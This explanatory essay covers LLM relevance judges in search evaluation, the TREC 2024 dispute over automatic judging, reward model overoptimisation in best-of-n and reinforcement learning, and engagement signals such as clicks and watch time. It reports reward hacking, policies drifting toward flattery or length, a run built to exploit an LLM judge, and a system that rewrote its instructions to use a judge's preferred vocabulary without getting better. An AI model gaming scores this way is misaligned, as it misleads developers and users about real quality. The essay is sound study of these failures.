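Ordinary raters have to guess what a stranger wanted, so Bing collected labels from people doing their own searches. Employees, contractors and members of the public marked results as good, neutral or bad during or soon after searching. This gave the team about 2.5 million pairs of a better and a worse result, in around ten languages. The team tried different prompts for the language model and kept the one that most often scored the better result higher. If the model and a human rater disagreed, the searcher's label showed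 which was right.

| Who labels | Accuracy, compared with typical crowd workers | Cost, compared with typical crowd workers |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft employees | +24% | 8 times |
| Best crowd workers | +19% | 5 times |
| GPT-4 | +28% | 1/20 |

GPT-4 was slightly more accurate than the employees and cost 1/160 as much. When Bing retrained parts of its ranker on the new labels and changed nothing else, relevance improved by about as much as it usually did in six months.

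These are a company's figures about its own product, and outsiders can't check them because the prompt and data are private. The searchers' labels also came with a description of what each person needed. Thomas and colleagues expect the judge to be less accurate on ordinary queries, which have no such description.

The team ran a public version of the experiment on 3,000 query-document pairs from a 2004 TREC collection. Each prompt contained the query, the document's text and definitions of three grades. The team switched five optional parts on and off to make 32 versions of the prompt. In one part, they told the model it was a search quality rater, and in another they asked it to imagine five raters. The most useful part was a request for separate scores for topic and trustworthiness before the final grade.

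The model's agreement with the original raters ranged from a kappa of 0.20 to 0.64, depending on the prompt. Two groups of trained human raters had reached 0.52 on other TREC documents. Asking the model for the separate scores raised kappa by 0.21 on average, while asking it to imagine five raters lowered kappa by 0.13.

An LLM judge can also give different grades when the same question is worded differently. The team rewrote the best prompt in 42 ways that meant the same thing, and kappa varied from 0.50 to 0.72 for no apparent reason. To check whether the best wording was just lucky, the team split the documents at random 1,000 times, each time choosing the best wording on one half and testing it on the other. The chosen wording beat the original prompt 989 times. Choosing prompts this way looks safe, at least when the new documents resemble the old ones.

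Thomas and colleagues also warned that a ranker optimised for LLM labels could learn the language model's quirks instead of returning more relevant results. They saw no sign of this at Bing, but thought the problem might appear as language models were used for more of the ranking.

### Why shared errors look like quality

Their concern was circularity, which arises when the judge and the system it judges make the same mistakes, for example because both use the same model or learned from the same data.

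Suppose ten passages match a query and five of them are useful. The LLM judge marks five as relevant, but it misses one useful passage and wrongly accepts one that merely repeats the query. Now compare the top five results of three rankers:

| Ranker | Top five results | Useful, according to people | Relevant, according to the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the judge's model | The four useful passages that the judge accepts, plus the repetitive one | 80% | 100% |
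| Works differently | The passage that the judge misses, three other useful ones, and a useless one that the judge rejects | 80% | 60% |
| Makes no mistakes | All five useful passages | 100% | 80% |

The first two rankers are equally good, but the judge puts them 40 points apart. The perfect ranker scores below the one that shares the judge's mistake. In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) quote Ian Soboroff of NIST on this point. He says that using a language model to write the correct answers sets that model "as a ceiling on performance".

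If the judge's errors were unrelated to the ranker's, a high score would be good evidence of quality. When they share errors, a ranker can also score higher because it resembles the judge, and separating the two causes requires asking people. This can happen without cheating, for example when a developer trains a ranker on labels from the judge's model, or chooses the best model on the market and the evaluators have chosen it too.

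### The TREC 2024 dispute

Upadhyay, Pradeep and Thakur (2024) released *UMBRELA*, an open-source reproduction of Bing's judge that runs on GPT-4o. TREC used it that year in a track on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search system finds passages and a language model writes an answer from them. The dispute concerned only the search part. Research groups submitted 75 runs, each containing one system's results for all 301 queries, and human raters judged results for 27 of those queries.

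Ranking the runs by UMBRELA's grades gave nearly the same order as ranking them by human grades, with a Kendall's tau of 0.89. The organisers concluded that the automatic grades could replace fully manual ones. They also tried having UMBRELA filter the passages before people judged them, and having people correct UMBRELA's grades. Neither method brought the ranking closer to the fully manual one, so they saw little benefit in paying for the human help.

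Clarke and Dietz (2024) rejected this conclusion in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, partly because of a run called uwc1, which the WaterlooClarke team had built to exploit automatic judging. The team took the top 20 passages from each of 15 preliminary rankings, had GPT-4o grade them all and then compare the best ones in pairs, and ranked the passages by the results. The run came 5th under UMBRELA and 28th under the human raters. The team's prompt differed from UMBRELA's, so the run gained from resembling the judge without copying it exactly.

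Some of that gap could be due to chance, since it comes from a single run judged on 27 queries. For its second run, uwc2, the same team reordered the track's baseline results by a language model's grades, which moved the baseline from 9th to 4th place under human judging. Ranking with an LLM judge can therefore improve results, so honest teams have good reason to build one into their systems.

Clarke and Dietz simulated all of them doing this by reordering every run by UMBRELA's grades. They then scored the results twice, with UMBRELA's grades and with human grades. The human scores rose, so the systems had really improved. But the two ways of scoring now disagreed on the order of 18% of pairs among the top 60 systems, up from 8%. Among the top five, the two rankings were closer to opposite than to identical, with a tau of −0.40. Twelve systems had an nDCG above 0.95 under UMBRELA's grades,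 which would leave almost nothing to improve, but between 0.68 and 0.72 under the human grades.

They also point out that, even before the simulation, UMBRELA agreed poorly with human assessors on how to rank the best runs. Among the top 20, tau was only 0.51, which means that the two rankings ordered about a quarter of the pairs differently. This is weaker evidence, because two groups of people would also disagree more about 20 similar systems than about 75 very different ones, and Clarke and Dietz don't report how much more.

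The defenders' best argument is still the overall ranking. When Clarke and Dietz removed the 15 worst runs, which are easy for any judge to spot, tau fell only to 0.84. Thomas and colleagues add that Bing had seen no loss of quality from machine labels, and that training a cheap ranker to imitate a better and more expensive model may be what a developer wants. That is a reasonable use of LLM labels, but checking whether the cheap ranker is any good still requires other labels. The TREC result supports using UMBRELA to separate good systems from bad ones when few of them contain an LLM judge, but not to pick the best among systems that do.

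Clarke and Dietz go further and argue that only people can provide a gold standard, because search systems exist to serve people. Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues (2023), in *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment*, had described a range of ways to divide the work between people and machines. Their test with GPT-3.5 produced a tau of 0.86, but they still advised against giving up human judging. The Bing study complicates Clarke and Dietz's argument, because GPT-4 predicted searchers' preferences better than other people did. The searcher's own opinion has the special status, and hired raters have to guess it just as the model does.

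### Rankings that judges overrate

Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, tested directly whether LLM judges favour rankers that use language models. They made artificial rankings from the human grades in the 2019 and 2020 Deep Learning collections. One put 100 passages retrieved by BM25 in the best possible order, and five others contained deliberate mistakes. Gemini models judged these alongside the output of real rankers.

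For 2019, the best possible order scored an nDCG@10 of 0.89 under the human grades, and the best language model ranker scored 0.75. With Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge, the best possible order scored 0.86 and that ranker scored 0.95, and even the weakest language model ranker scored higher than the best possible order. Most of these rankers used versions of Google's older T5 model instead of Gemini, so the bias wasn't limited to the judge's own model family.

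However, the size of this reversal may be misleading. The best possible order came from the same human grades used to score it, so that side of the comparison is circular too. Even Parry and colleagues' new human raters scored only about 0.81 when measured against the original grades on the 2019 collection. Some of the apparent bias towards language models is probably ordinary disagreement with one set of raters. New human judgements of the same rankings would show how much.

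Balog and colleagues also found that the judges missed real differences. The human grades clearly separated all six artificial rankings, but on the 2019 queries the judges' ordering of them had a tau of only 0.60 with the human ordering. Gemini 1.5 Pro's grades showed no significant difference between two real rankers that the human grades separated with p < 0.001. They did show a difference between two others that people had judged about equal.

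One reason may be that LLM judges give high grades too easily. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran versions of UMBRELA's prompt on four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. On the four-grade scale, the models graded 45 to 67% of passages higher than the human raters had, and only 5 to 12% lower. Most of the errors were small, such as grading a useless passage as "related".

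If a judge raised every grade by the same amount, the order of the systems wouldn't change. But the scale has a maximum, so inflation narrows the gaps between the better results. In Balog and colleagues' data, two rankers that were 0.058 apart by the human grades were 0.035 apart by Gemini 1.5 Pro's.

Inflation also depends on things unrelated to usefulness. Yu and colleagues took passages that people and models had both marked as irrelevant and inserted the query, such as "do goldfish grow", at the start. Gemma then graded most of them as perfectly relevant, while Mistral and Qwen did so much less often. When the researchers inserted a sentence that answered the question without using its words, the models rarely gave the top grade. Shortening a passage tended to lower its grade even when a check by another language model found the meaning unchanged.

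Not all LLM judges are lenient. The four models in this test were small, and in the Bing team's public experiment GPT-4 was stricter than the human raters, marking 44% of documents as irrelevant compared with their 33%. A developer has to measure the direction of the bias for each model and prompt.

### AI feedback and related models

When an LLM judge's preference labels replace human ones in language model training, developers call them AI feedback. In Anthropic's 2022 method, Constitutional AI, a language model compared answers against written principles. Its choices replaced human labels for harmlessness, while people still labelled helpfulness. Language models also labelled most of the data for Liu and colleagues' Skywork-Reward-V2, and they usually check the answers for rubric rewards.

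Circularity is more direct here, because the judge may be grading text it could have written. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate answers from its own model higher than people would. Dietz and colleagues explain that a judge tends to give high scores to text to which it assigns high probability, and it assigns the highest probability to its own model's text.

A model may rate its own answers highly because they are better, so researchers need human votes on the same answers to measure self-preference. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues compared model and human votes in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than humans did, and an early version of Claude gave its own a win rate about 25% higher. GPT-3.5 did not favor its own answers. The researchers considered their data too limited to determine whether the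 models were biased toward their own answers.

Balog and colleagues looked for something similar in search and didn't find it. They sampled 4,000 query-passage pairs, spread evenly over the four human grades. One Gemini model rewrote the passages and another judged both versions. The rewritten passages got no higher grades than the originals.

Stylistic preferences may affect relevance judgments less than they affect choices between two chatbot answers, since the rewritten passages still contained the same facts.

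Preference leakage is harder to notice, because the judge isn't rating its own answers. Suppose a developer trains a smaller model on answers written by model G. The smaller model picks up G's phrasing and habits along with its knowledge. If the developer then uses G to compare the smaller model with a rival trained on answers from another source, G will tend to favour the smaller model. Li, Sun and colleagues named the problem in *Preference Leakage* (2025) and found it when the judge and the model that wrote the training data were the same, when one had learned from the other, and when both belonged to the same family.

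This is the language model counterpart of uwc1, but the resemblance comes from training data rather than a deliberate plan. The consequences can go beyond a wrong place in a ranking, because if the judge's choices also train the reward model, the policy learns whatever the judge overrates.

### Checking the judge

Search researchers can look for such errors using decades of stored human judgements. They can run a new judge on an old collection and compare its grades and its ranking of search systems with the human ones. *Judging the Judges* (Rahmani, Siro and colleagues, 2025) did this with 42 sets of LLM labels for queries from TREC's 2023 Deep Learning track. Many of the sets ranked the systems consistently but differed in how generous their grades were.

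Old preference labels are less useful for this purpose because they cover answers from older models, and a judge that agrees with people on those answers may still misgrade the current policy's. Search has a milder version of this problem, since old collections contain few systems built on modern language models. The judge's training data may also have included a public collection, which would inflate its measured agreement with people. TREC's 2024 queries were new, so memorised grades can't explain the tau of 0.89.

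Bing's safeguards are the most thoroughly tested. Bing uses searchers' own labels to choose prompts. Every week, trained raters regrade a sample of the language model's recent judgments, and Bing also regrades a fixed set of queries to catch sudden changes. Thomas and colleagues report that large shifts in disagreement are rare, and that investigations find the language model right as often as the human raters.

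A cheaper approach is to send only the doubtful cases to people. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) describes a method that uses a few human grades to calibrate an LLM judge's scores and estimate a confidence level for each one. Calibration matters because Yu and colleagues found that the probabilities their models gave to their own grades did not help identify the wrong ones. Qwen's average confidence on the 2019 queries was 0.977 when it correctly marked a passage as relevant and 0.976 when it did so incorrectly.

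Swapping the order of two passages was a better way to detect likely errors. The models chose a different passage after the swap on 24 to 45% of pairs. When they chose the same passage both times, the choice was correct in 85 to 93% of cases. Developers who collect AI feedback can make the same check on pairs of answers, though each label then takes two judgments instead of one. The check won't detect a bias that doesn't depend on order, such as a judge model's preference for its own style.

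People who review a language model judge's grades can miss its mistakes. Dietz and colleagues cite experiments in which people who saw a language model's answer first tended to agree with it, even when it was clearly wrong. They suggest planting some wrong labels to check whether reviewers are paying attention, a method similar to one used in security training, but they don't test the idea.

They also propose keeping one model only for judging, or taking a majority vote among several and excluding any related to the system under test. Valence, which offers AI coaching for employees, found that its judge overestimated how well the coaching worked, compared with human assessments. It now uses separate models to coach and to score, and calibrates the scores against human labels, but *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* gives no figures for how much this helped. Even models from different companies are trained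 on much of the same text. In Gehrmann's test, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with each other more often than human raters did, so a panel of five such judges may provide far fewer than five independent judgments.

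## What happens when a system is optimised against a learned score

A reward model can judge nearly all of a language model's answers correctly and still lead developers to bad ones. Suppose a model always gives one of three answers to a question:

| Answer | How often the model writes it | True quality | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

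The reward model scores C, the worst answer, slightly above the other two. The language model seldom writes C, so on random pairs of different answers the reward model scores the better one higher 92% of the time. The correlation between score and quality is 0.88.

Now suppose the developer uses best-of-n sampling and returns the highest-scoring of n answers:

| n | Returns A | Returns B | Returns C | Average score | Average true quality |
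|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 9.6% | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 81.6% | 0.1% | 18.3% | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| 50 | 36.4% | 0% | 63.6% | 0.63 | 0.58 |

Quality rises at first because the system returns B only if all n answers are B, which soon becomes very unlikely. It then falls because the system returns C if any answer is C, and the chance of that, 1 − 0.98ⁿ, keeps growing. Quality peaks at n = 4. From n = 19 onwards, users would be better off with the first answer the model wrote. The average score keeps rising as n grows, so a developer who watched only the score would see steady progress.

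Overoptimisation therefore begins after n = 4 here, but up to n = 18 the developer still does better than with no selection. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes using the term "reward hacking" only when the proxy correlated with true quality for the starting policy's answers and the result is worse than that policy's. By that definition, reward hacking starts at n = 19.

A flawed score doesn't always produce this curve. If the reward model gave C a score of 0.60, more samples would keep helping. If it overrated all three answers by the same amount, its choices wouldn't change. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which a decline is inevitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) lists the possible shapes from that work: steady improvement, a rise and then a fall, an immediate decline, and a decline followed by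 improvement.

### A reward model in place of people

Tracing such a curve for a real language model would take a huge number of human labels, because each point needs its own comparisons. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human raters with the 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's InstructGPT work and treated its scores as the truth, or "gold". They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the labels. Finally, they optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

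They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. For best-of-n, this divergence has a simple formula, log n − (n − 1)/n, with natural logarithms. The gold score, counted from the starting policy's average, followed one of two curves:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β × log d)

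Here α describes the early benefit and β how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.5 for β, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 1, or about six samples, where the gain is 0.5. At d = 2, or about 150 samples, the gain is back to zero. With the same values, the reinforcement learning curve peaks at a d of about 2.7 with a gain of 1.36, though in practice the two methods have different coefficients.

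Gao and colleagues chose these formulas because they fitted the data well, and they had no theory that predicted them. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right for very small d, where its slope becomes infinite. But the best-of-n formula, which the team settled on using data up to n = 1,000, then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

Reinforcement learning needed much more KL divergence than best-of-n to produce the same improvement or the same decline. Best-of-n stays close to the starting policy, whereas each step of reinforcement learning builds on the policy from the step before. A KL divergence of 5 can therefore mean heavy optimisation with best-of-n but light optimisation with reinforcement learning. At equal proxy scores, the two methods' curves looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher gold score before that score declined.

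Larger reward models did better. In reinforcement learning, α was about the same for all sizes and β shrank as the reward model grew, so a larger reward model brought a similar early benefit and lost it more slowly. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Training once on four times as many comparisons made a large difference, but repeating the same comparisons four times had no effect.

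A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, because it started from a better level, but both peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. The comparison covered only these two sizes.

### What the gold score leaves out

The gold score is the output of a reward model trained on people's choices. If InstructGPT's raters overrated confident answers, the gold model probably does too, and would then score a more confident policy higher. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this gap between labels and what people really want is a separate source of overoptimisation that their setup can't capture.

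The labels were also cleaner than human ones, because the answer with the higher gold score always won. The gold model and the proxies were all GPT-3 models, so they may have shared mistakes that a person would catch. All three simplifications would tend to make the proxies look safer than they are, so the shape of the curve is more believable than the point where it turns.

Gao and colleagues also warned that their policies weren't capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the laws might not hold for policies that were. Today's models are far more capable, which is a good reason not to extend the 2022 curves to them.

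### How much optimisation the labels can support

The 2022 experiment didn't produce a clean rule for how the amount of preference data affects the result. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

In a simplified model, answer quality follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A policy with a KL divergence of K can't improve average quality by more than σ√(2K), however good its information. With K = 2, the limit is two standard deviations. The comparisons set a second limit, because M comparisons can provide information about at most 2M answers, and even the best of those has a limited expected quality. The lower of the two limits determines the result.

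So the KL divergence a developer allows should grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. If it grows more slowly, some of the information in the labels goes unused, and if it grows faster, the extra optimisation mostly fits the reward model's mistakes. The achievable gain also grows slowly as labels are added. In the simplest version of the formula, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises it by only 41%.

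To test this, the team used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and scored 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached at any n. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks. Plain log M explained 99.0%, so this experiment can't distinguish between them, but it rules out growth in proportion to M, which explained 57%.

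When noise flipped about a third of the labels, the fit fell to around 95 or 96%, and plain log M fit very slightly better than the square root for the smallest proxy. For the two larger proxies, the square root's advantage was clearer when the labels were clean. Because the experiment records the best point on each curve, it shows how much a developer could gain by stopping at the right moment, but not how much they would lose by continuing. The gold score is still synthetic, and the experiment simulated reinforcement learning by reweighting existing answers instead of training a policy.

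Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, used human ratings instead of a gold model. Their data included summaries, translations and stories that several people had rated. They wanted to predict, before any optimisation, how much better people would find the results of optimising a given proxy. Their formula is

gain ≈ A√KL + B × KL

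which has the same form as Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curve, with A as α and B as −β. Here, however, both coefficients come from the ratings. A is √2 times the covariance between proxy and human rating, divided by the proxy's standard deviation. If the two have a correlation of 0.5, a KL divergence of 0.10 should raise the average rating by about 0.22 standard deviations before the correction for B. A negative B means that the benefit is already starting to level off.

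The researchers estimated A and B on 30% of the items in each dataset and predicted the gain on the rest. Using both coefficients gave smaller errors than using A alone. But they tested the formula only up to a KL divergence of 0.10, and even picking the better of two answers produces 0.19. When they trained a model with direct preference optimisation, the gain, as scored by a reward model, was about half what their idealised method would have achieved at the same divergence. Their work is a useful check on the start of the curve, but the decline that worries developers occurs at much higher divergences.

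### When the highest scores are the least reliable

Random errors make a score less useful without making it harmful. If a reward model's errors follow a normal distribution and don't depend on the answer's quality, part of each increase in score is luck and the rest is a real gain. When the errors and true quality have the same variance, half of the increase is real. Gao and colleagues point out that with such errors, true quality would never fall as the score rises, so they can't explain the decline the team saw.

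A decline needs errors that are worse among the top scores. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) describes a simple case. Right answers score higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers are more spread out. With few samples, the higher average decides. With many samples, the winner comes from the extreme end, where the group with the wider spread has the advantage. If both groups follow normal distributions, the wrong answers catch up at roughly

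n = exp((difference in averages)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²))

If right answers score 1 point higher on average and the standard deviations differ by 0.4, the turning point comes at about 23 samples. If they differ by 0.3, it comes at about 260. A small change in the reward model can therefore move the turning point a long way, which makes it hard to choose a safe number of samples from general experience.

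Average accuracy can hide such a fault because best-of-n depends heavily on the top of the score range. With 64 samples, nearly half of the answers it returns come from the top 1% of scores. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, examined how often the highest scores are wrong in practice. They used public data from the Preference Proxy Evaluations benchmark, covering 13 reward models and five tasks, with 32 answers to each question. Every answer had a correctness check, so they didn't need a gold model.

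In 59 of the 65 combinations of reward model and task, the four highest-scoring answers were correct at least as often as the average answer. The other six combinations all involved writing short programs. With one reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, the share of correct programs peaked when the model chose between 2 programs and had fallen by 5.9 percentage points when it chose among 32. Three other reward models lowered the share from the start. Compared with taking a program at random, choosing among 32 lowered it by 16.5 points with Starling-7B, 17.1 with InternLM2-7B and 7.6 with Nemotron-340B. The Nemotron model has 340 billion parameters, so making a reward model larger is not enough to prevent this decline.

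Gui and colleagues also generated 256 answers to each problem in two mathematics benchmarks and scored them with four reward models. When the reward models received both question and answer, none of the accuracy curves showed a statistically clear decline. When the researchers left out the question, only the Tulu reward model's curve did, with accuracy peaking at n = 4 and falling 6 points by n = 256. The changed input format may partly explain this, because there was no clear drop when the researchers kept the format and masked the question.

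These results suggest that best-of-n doesn't always turn harmful after a few dozen samples. With a decent reward model and a moderate n, it usually doesn't, at least for questions with right answers. The results are weaker evidence about helpfulness, where a reward model may favour answers that only look good, and they don't cover the much stronger optimisation in a long training run.

### Length, formatting and familiar words

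Length is the best-documented feature that optimisation exploits. Longer answers often contain more useful information, so raters often prefer them, and the reward model learns to score longer answers higher, which is partly correct.

A reward model can go wrong by extending a pattern beyond the answers it was trained on. Suppose each extra 100 words improves an answer by 0.2 up to 300 words and makes it worse by 0.05 after that. If the reward model learned only from answers of 100 to 300 words, it may add 0.2 per 100 words without limit. At 900 words, its score would be 1.2 higher than at 300, while the answer would be 0.3 worse. The labels could all be right, since the raters never saw an answer that long. Gao and colleagues make the same point with length and mention that, in other InstructGPT experiments, optimised policies wrote very long answers where people would have preferred short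 ones.

Overoptimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied direct preference optimisation and related methods, using GPT-4 to compare the trained models' answers with reference answers. The win rate followed the same kind of curve that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning, and their formula had half the typical error of a quadratic one.

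The researchers then added a length correction to discourage the policy from gaining reward through length. This changed the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence, but overoptimisation continued and may have got worse. One possible reason is that length is just the easiest feature to exploit, so a policy that can no longer gain from it exploits the next easiest. The researchers also found that smaller models, and models with a tighter limit on KL divergence, relied more on simple features such as length. A strict limit may therefore keep a policy close to its starting point while encouraging cruder ways of raising the score.

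A policy could exploit formatting in a similar way, since formatting played a part in many of the disputed pairs that Zhang and colleagues examined. There are fewer measurements of what happens when developers optimise hard against a score that favours headings and lists. A policy that learned this preference would add bullet points even where they are inappropriate, such as in a condolence letter.

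Wording can have the same effect. Wahi describes a production system that had to find defects and explain its reasons, and that revised its own instructions to satisfy an LLM judge. When one revision adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, the share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in identifying defects stayed the same. Nobody had retrained the model, so this kind of exploitation needs only a score and a way to keep changes that raise it.

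### How much the remedies help

The KL penalty is the standard remedy. In the three-answer example, if training finds the best policy for each value of β, the strength of the penalty, average true quality is 0.82 with β at 0.1 and 0.85 with β at 0.02. It falls to 0.55 with β at 0.005, because the penalty is then too weak to stop the policy from favouring C. The penalty helps a lot if the developer sets β correctly, but the developer can't determine the correct value from the score alone.

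Gao and colleagues tested KL penalties of different strengths. The gold score at any given KL divergence was the same with and without a penalty, so a penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training earlier. The penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between proxy and gold. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

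With best-of-n, a developer can limit n instead. Gui and colleagues used half of the questions to choose a limit for each combination of reward model and task, then tested it on the other half. Compared with always using 32 answers, this raised the share of correct answers by an average of 0.85 percentage points across all 65 combinations. On the six with unreliable top scores, the gain was 9.2 points. Choosing the limit requires answers of known quality, which are easy to get for programs but hard to get for advice.

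A softer rule, which usually picks a high-scoring answer but not always the highest, did about as well, with 0.68 points overall, which could be due to chance, and 9.2 on the six bad combinations. In robot control, *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that soft selection helped only modestly and that no single setting was best for both safety and task success under every kind of scoring error.

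Developers can also combine several reward models in an ensemble, for instance by taking the lowest of their scores. Suppose a second reward model scores A, B and C at 0.60, 0.50 and 0.45. The lowest scores are then 0.60, 0.48 and 0.45, and A wins almost every time at n = 50. If the second reward model instead gave C a score of 0.63, C would still win. An ensemble removes the mistakes its members don't share, but reward models trained on the same labels have many mistakes in common. This fits a 2023 finding, cited in *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), that ensembles reduce reward hacking without eliminating it.

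Fresh labels get closer to the cause. The developer optimises for a while, has people judge the new policy's answers, trains a new reward model and continues. If k rounds each cover an equal share of d, Gao and colleagues' formula implies that the final gold score rises by

β × d × log k

With α at 1 and β at 0.5, a single run to d = 4 gains 1.23, while four rounds of d = 1, each with a new reward model, gain 1 each, or 4 in total. Each round stops while its reward model is still fairly reliable. The calculation assumes that every new reward model is as good as the first and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues didn't test it. Repeated rounds also can't remove the raters' own biases.

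### Choosing documents and writing answers

Even a bad search ranker can only return pages that already exist. Best-of-n sampling is similar, because the reward model only ranks responses the policy has already generated. In reinforcement learning, the score also changes which responses the policy generates next.

Suppose the policy has a one-in-a-million chance of writing a certain bad answer, which the reward model scores 2 points higher than all the others. Best-of-100 would find it in about 0.01% of cases. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, the ideal result of training multiplies the odds of that answer by e²⁰, or about 485 million, so the policy writes it more than 99% of the time. As Wahi notes, a language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so training can make an answer common even if the original policy would almost never write it.

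Training might never find that answer, because the policy learns only from answers it has written, but it can get there in small steps. An answer with slightly too much flattery scores a little higher, the policy writes more like it, and some of the next samples flatter even more. By the end, the policy's answers are unlike any that the raters labelled.

Search rankers can overfit their labels too, and Parry and colleagues would suspect it of any system that scored well above 0.81 on their collection. But training a ranker on relevance judgements corresponds to training a reward model on preference labels, since both fit a score to people's judgements. Search engineers can detect overfitting at that step by testing the ranker on unseen queries, provided that these resemble real ones. Reward model developers can do the same with new preference pairs. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence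 that reward models with the same error on unseen pairs hold up equally well under optimisation. However, those pairs can't contain the kind of answer the policy will write only after training.

The objection is stronger when it concerns the number of candidates. A search engine may choose from a million pages, far more than the 50 or 100 samples in typical best-of-n. If it overrates one page in 10,000, a million pages include a hundred overrated ones, enough to fill the first ten pages of results. Best-of-50 would include a candidate that rare only 0.5% of the time. Search is therefore at least as vulnerable to unreliable top scores as best-of-n, and only choosing among candidates does not in itself protect it.

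Rankers have this protection because the documents stay the same. Engineers can have raters judge the hundred bad pages, correct the ranker and expect the pages to be no worse the next day, at least until publishers adapt to the ranking. After a developer corrects a reward model and resumes training, the policy starts to write different answers, some of which may exploit a different mistake in the reward model. Clarke and Dietz's simulation also suggests that errors can be fairly mild when a system only chooses among existing documents, since reordering the TREC runs by an LLM judge's grades still raised their scores under human judgments.

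This gives developers a reason to leave the policy unchanged and use the score only to choose among sampled answers. Gans (2026) makes the economic case for this in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*. Training builds one set of priorities into the policy, and hard optimisation removes answers that would have been better under another. If the priorities change, or the score turns out to reward something irrelevant, a developer who chooses among samples can switch to a new score without retraining. However, returning the best of 50 answers requires generating all 50 for every request. Gans concludes that training makes more sense when the goal is stable and sampling takes a lot of compute, and he recommends a stronger KL penalty when developers can't be sure of the goal.

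## Clicks, watch time and thumbs-up as measures of value

A company with a live product can use its users' behavior instead of relying on paid raters. It can record what users click, how long they stay, whether they come back and which answers they mark with a thumbs-up. These usage signals cost almost nothing to collect, and new ones keep arriving as products and tastes change. *On YouTube's recommendation system* reports that YouTube's recommender learns from over 80 billion signals a day.

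Users also know things that raters have to guess, so Bing's team treated searchers' own labels as the standard for its LLM judge. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes the same argument about chatbots. Trained raters follow guidelines that researchers wrote, and those guidelines may not reflect ordinary users' priorities.

People click, watch and reply for many reasons. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2021) points out that someone may reply to a post because it made them angry, or watch addictive videos out of temptation. A company that optimises replies or viewing time has therefore chosen another proxy for value. Search and recommender companies have spent years finding out what besides value affects each signal and trying to correct for it.

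### Clicks and the order of results

People usually read a page of search results from the top, so the first result gets clicks partly because it comes first. Search researchers call this position bias. A simple model separates the two causes:

P(click) = P(user looks at that position) × P(user clicks after looking)

Suppose 90% of users look at the first result and 30% look at the fifth. Page A, in first place, gets clicks from 18% of users, and page B, in fifth place, from 12%. Of the users who looked at A, 20% clicked on it, compared with 40% for B. A ranker trained on raw clicks would keep A first, where it would continue to get more clicks than B.

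Engineers can estimate how often people look at each position by shuffling the results for a small share of searches. Every page then appears in every position equally often, so differences in clicks between positions come from the positions themselves. They can then divide each click by the chance that the user looked that far down. If only 2% of users look at the twentieth result, one click there counts as 50, so a few such clicks can have a large influence.

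The correction also estimates only how attractive a page's title and summary are to someone who sees them, and a misleading title can be very attractive.

### YouTube's move from views to survey answers

YouTube at first ranked videos by popularity, and its later recommendations still favoured videos that people clicked on, even if the titles were misleading. It gives the example of a viewer who wants highlights from a Wimbledon match. The title and thumbnail of one video suggest that it has footage, but it shows someone in a bedroom talking about the match. The viewer tries another video and finds another fan talking. YouTube counted both clicks as views, even though neither video showed the highlights.

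In 2012 YouTube began to reward videos for watch time, the number of minutes people spend watching them. In *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, its explanation of the change to video makers, YouTube admitted that the old system had rewarded videos for attracting clicks. The new system favoured videos that lengthened a viewer's whole session, including whatever they watched next. Views immediately fell by 20%, while total viewing time rose.

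So the same change looked like a failure by one measure and a success by the other. The rise in watch time couldn't show that YouTube had chosen the better measure, because the new system was designed to increase watch time. At the time, YouTube took more viewing as a sign that people were happier with what they found. In a later account, YouTube was less sure, and mentioned people staying up late watching random videos instead of learning a language.

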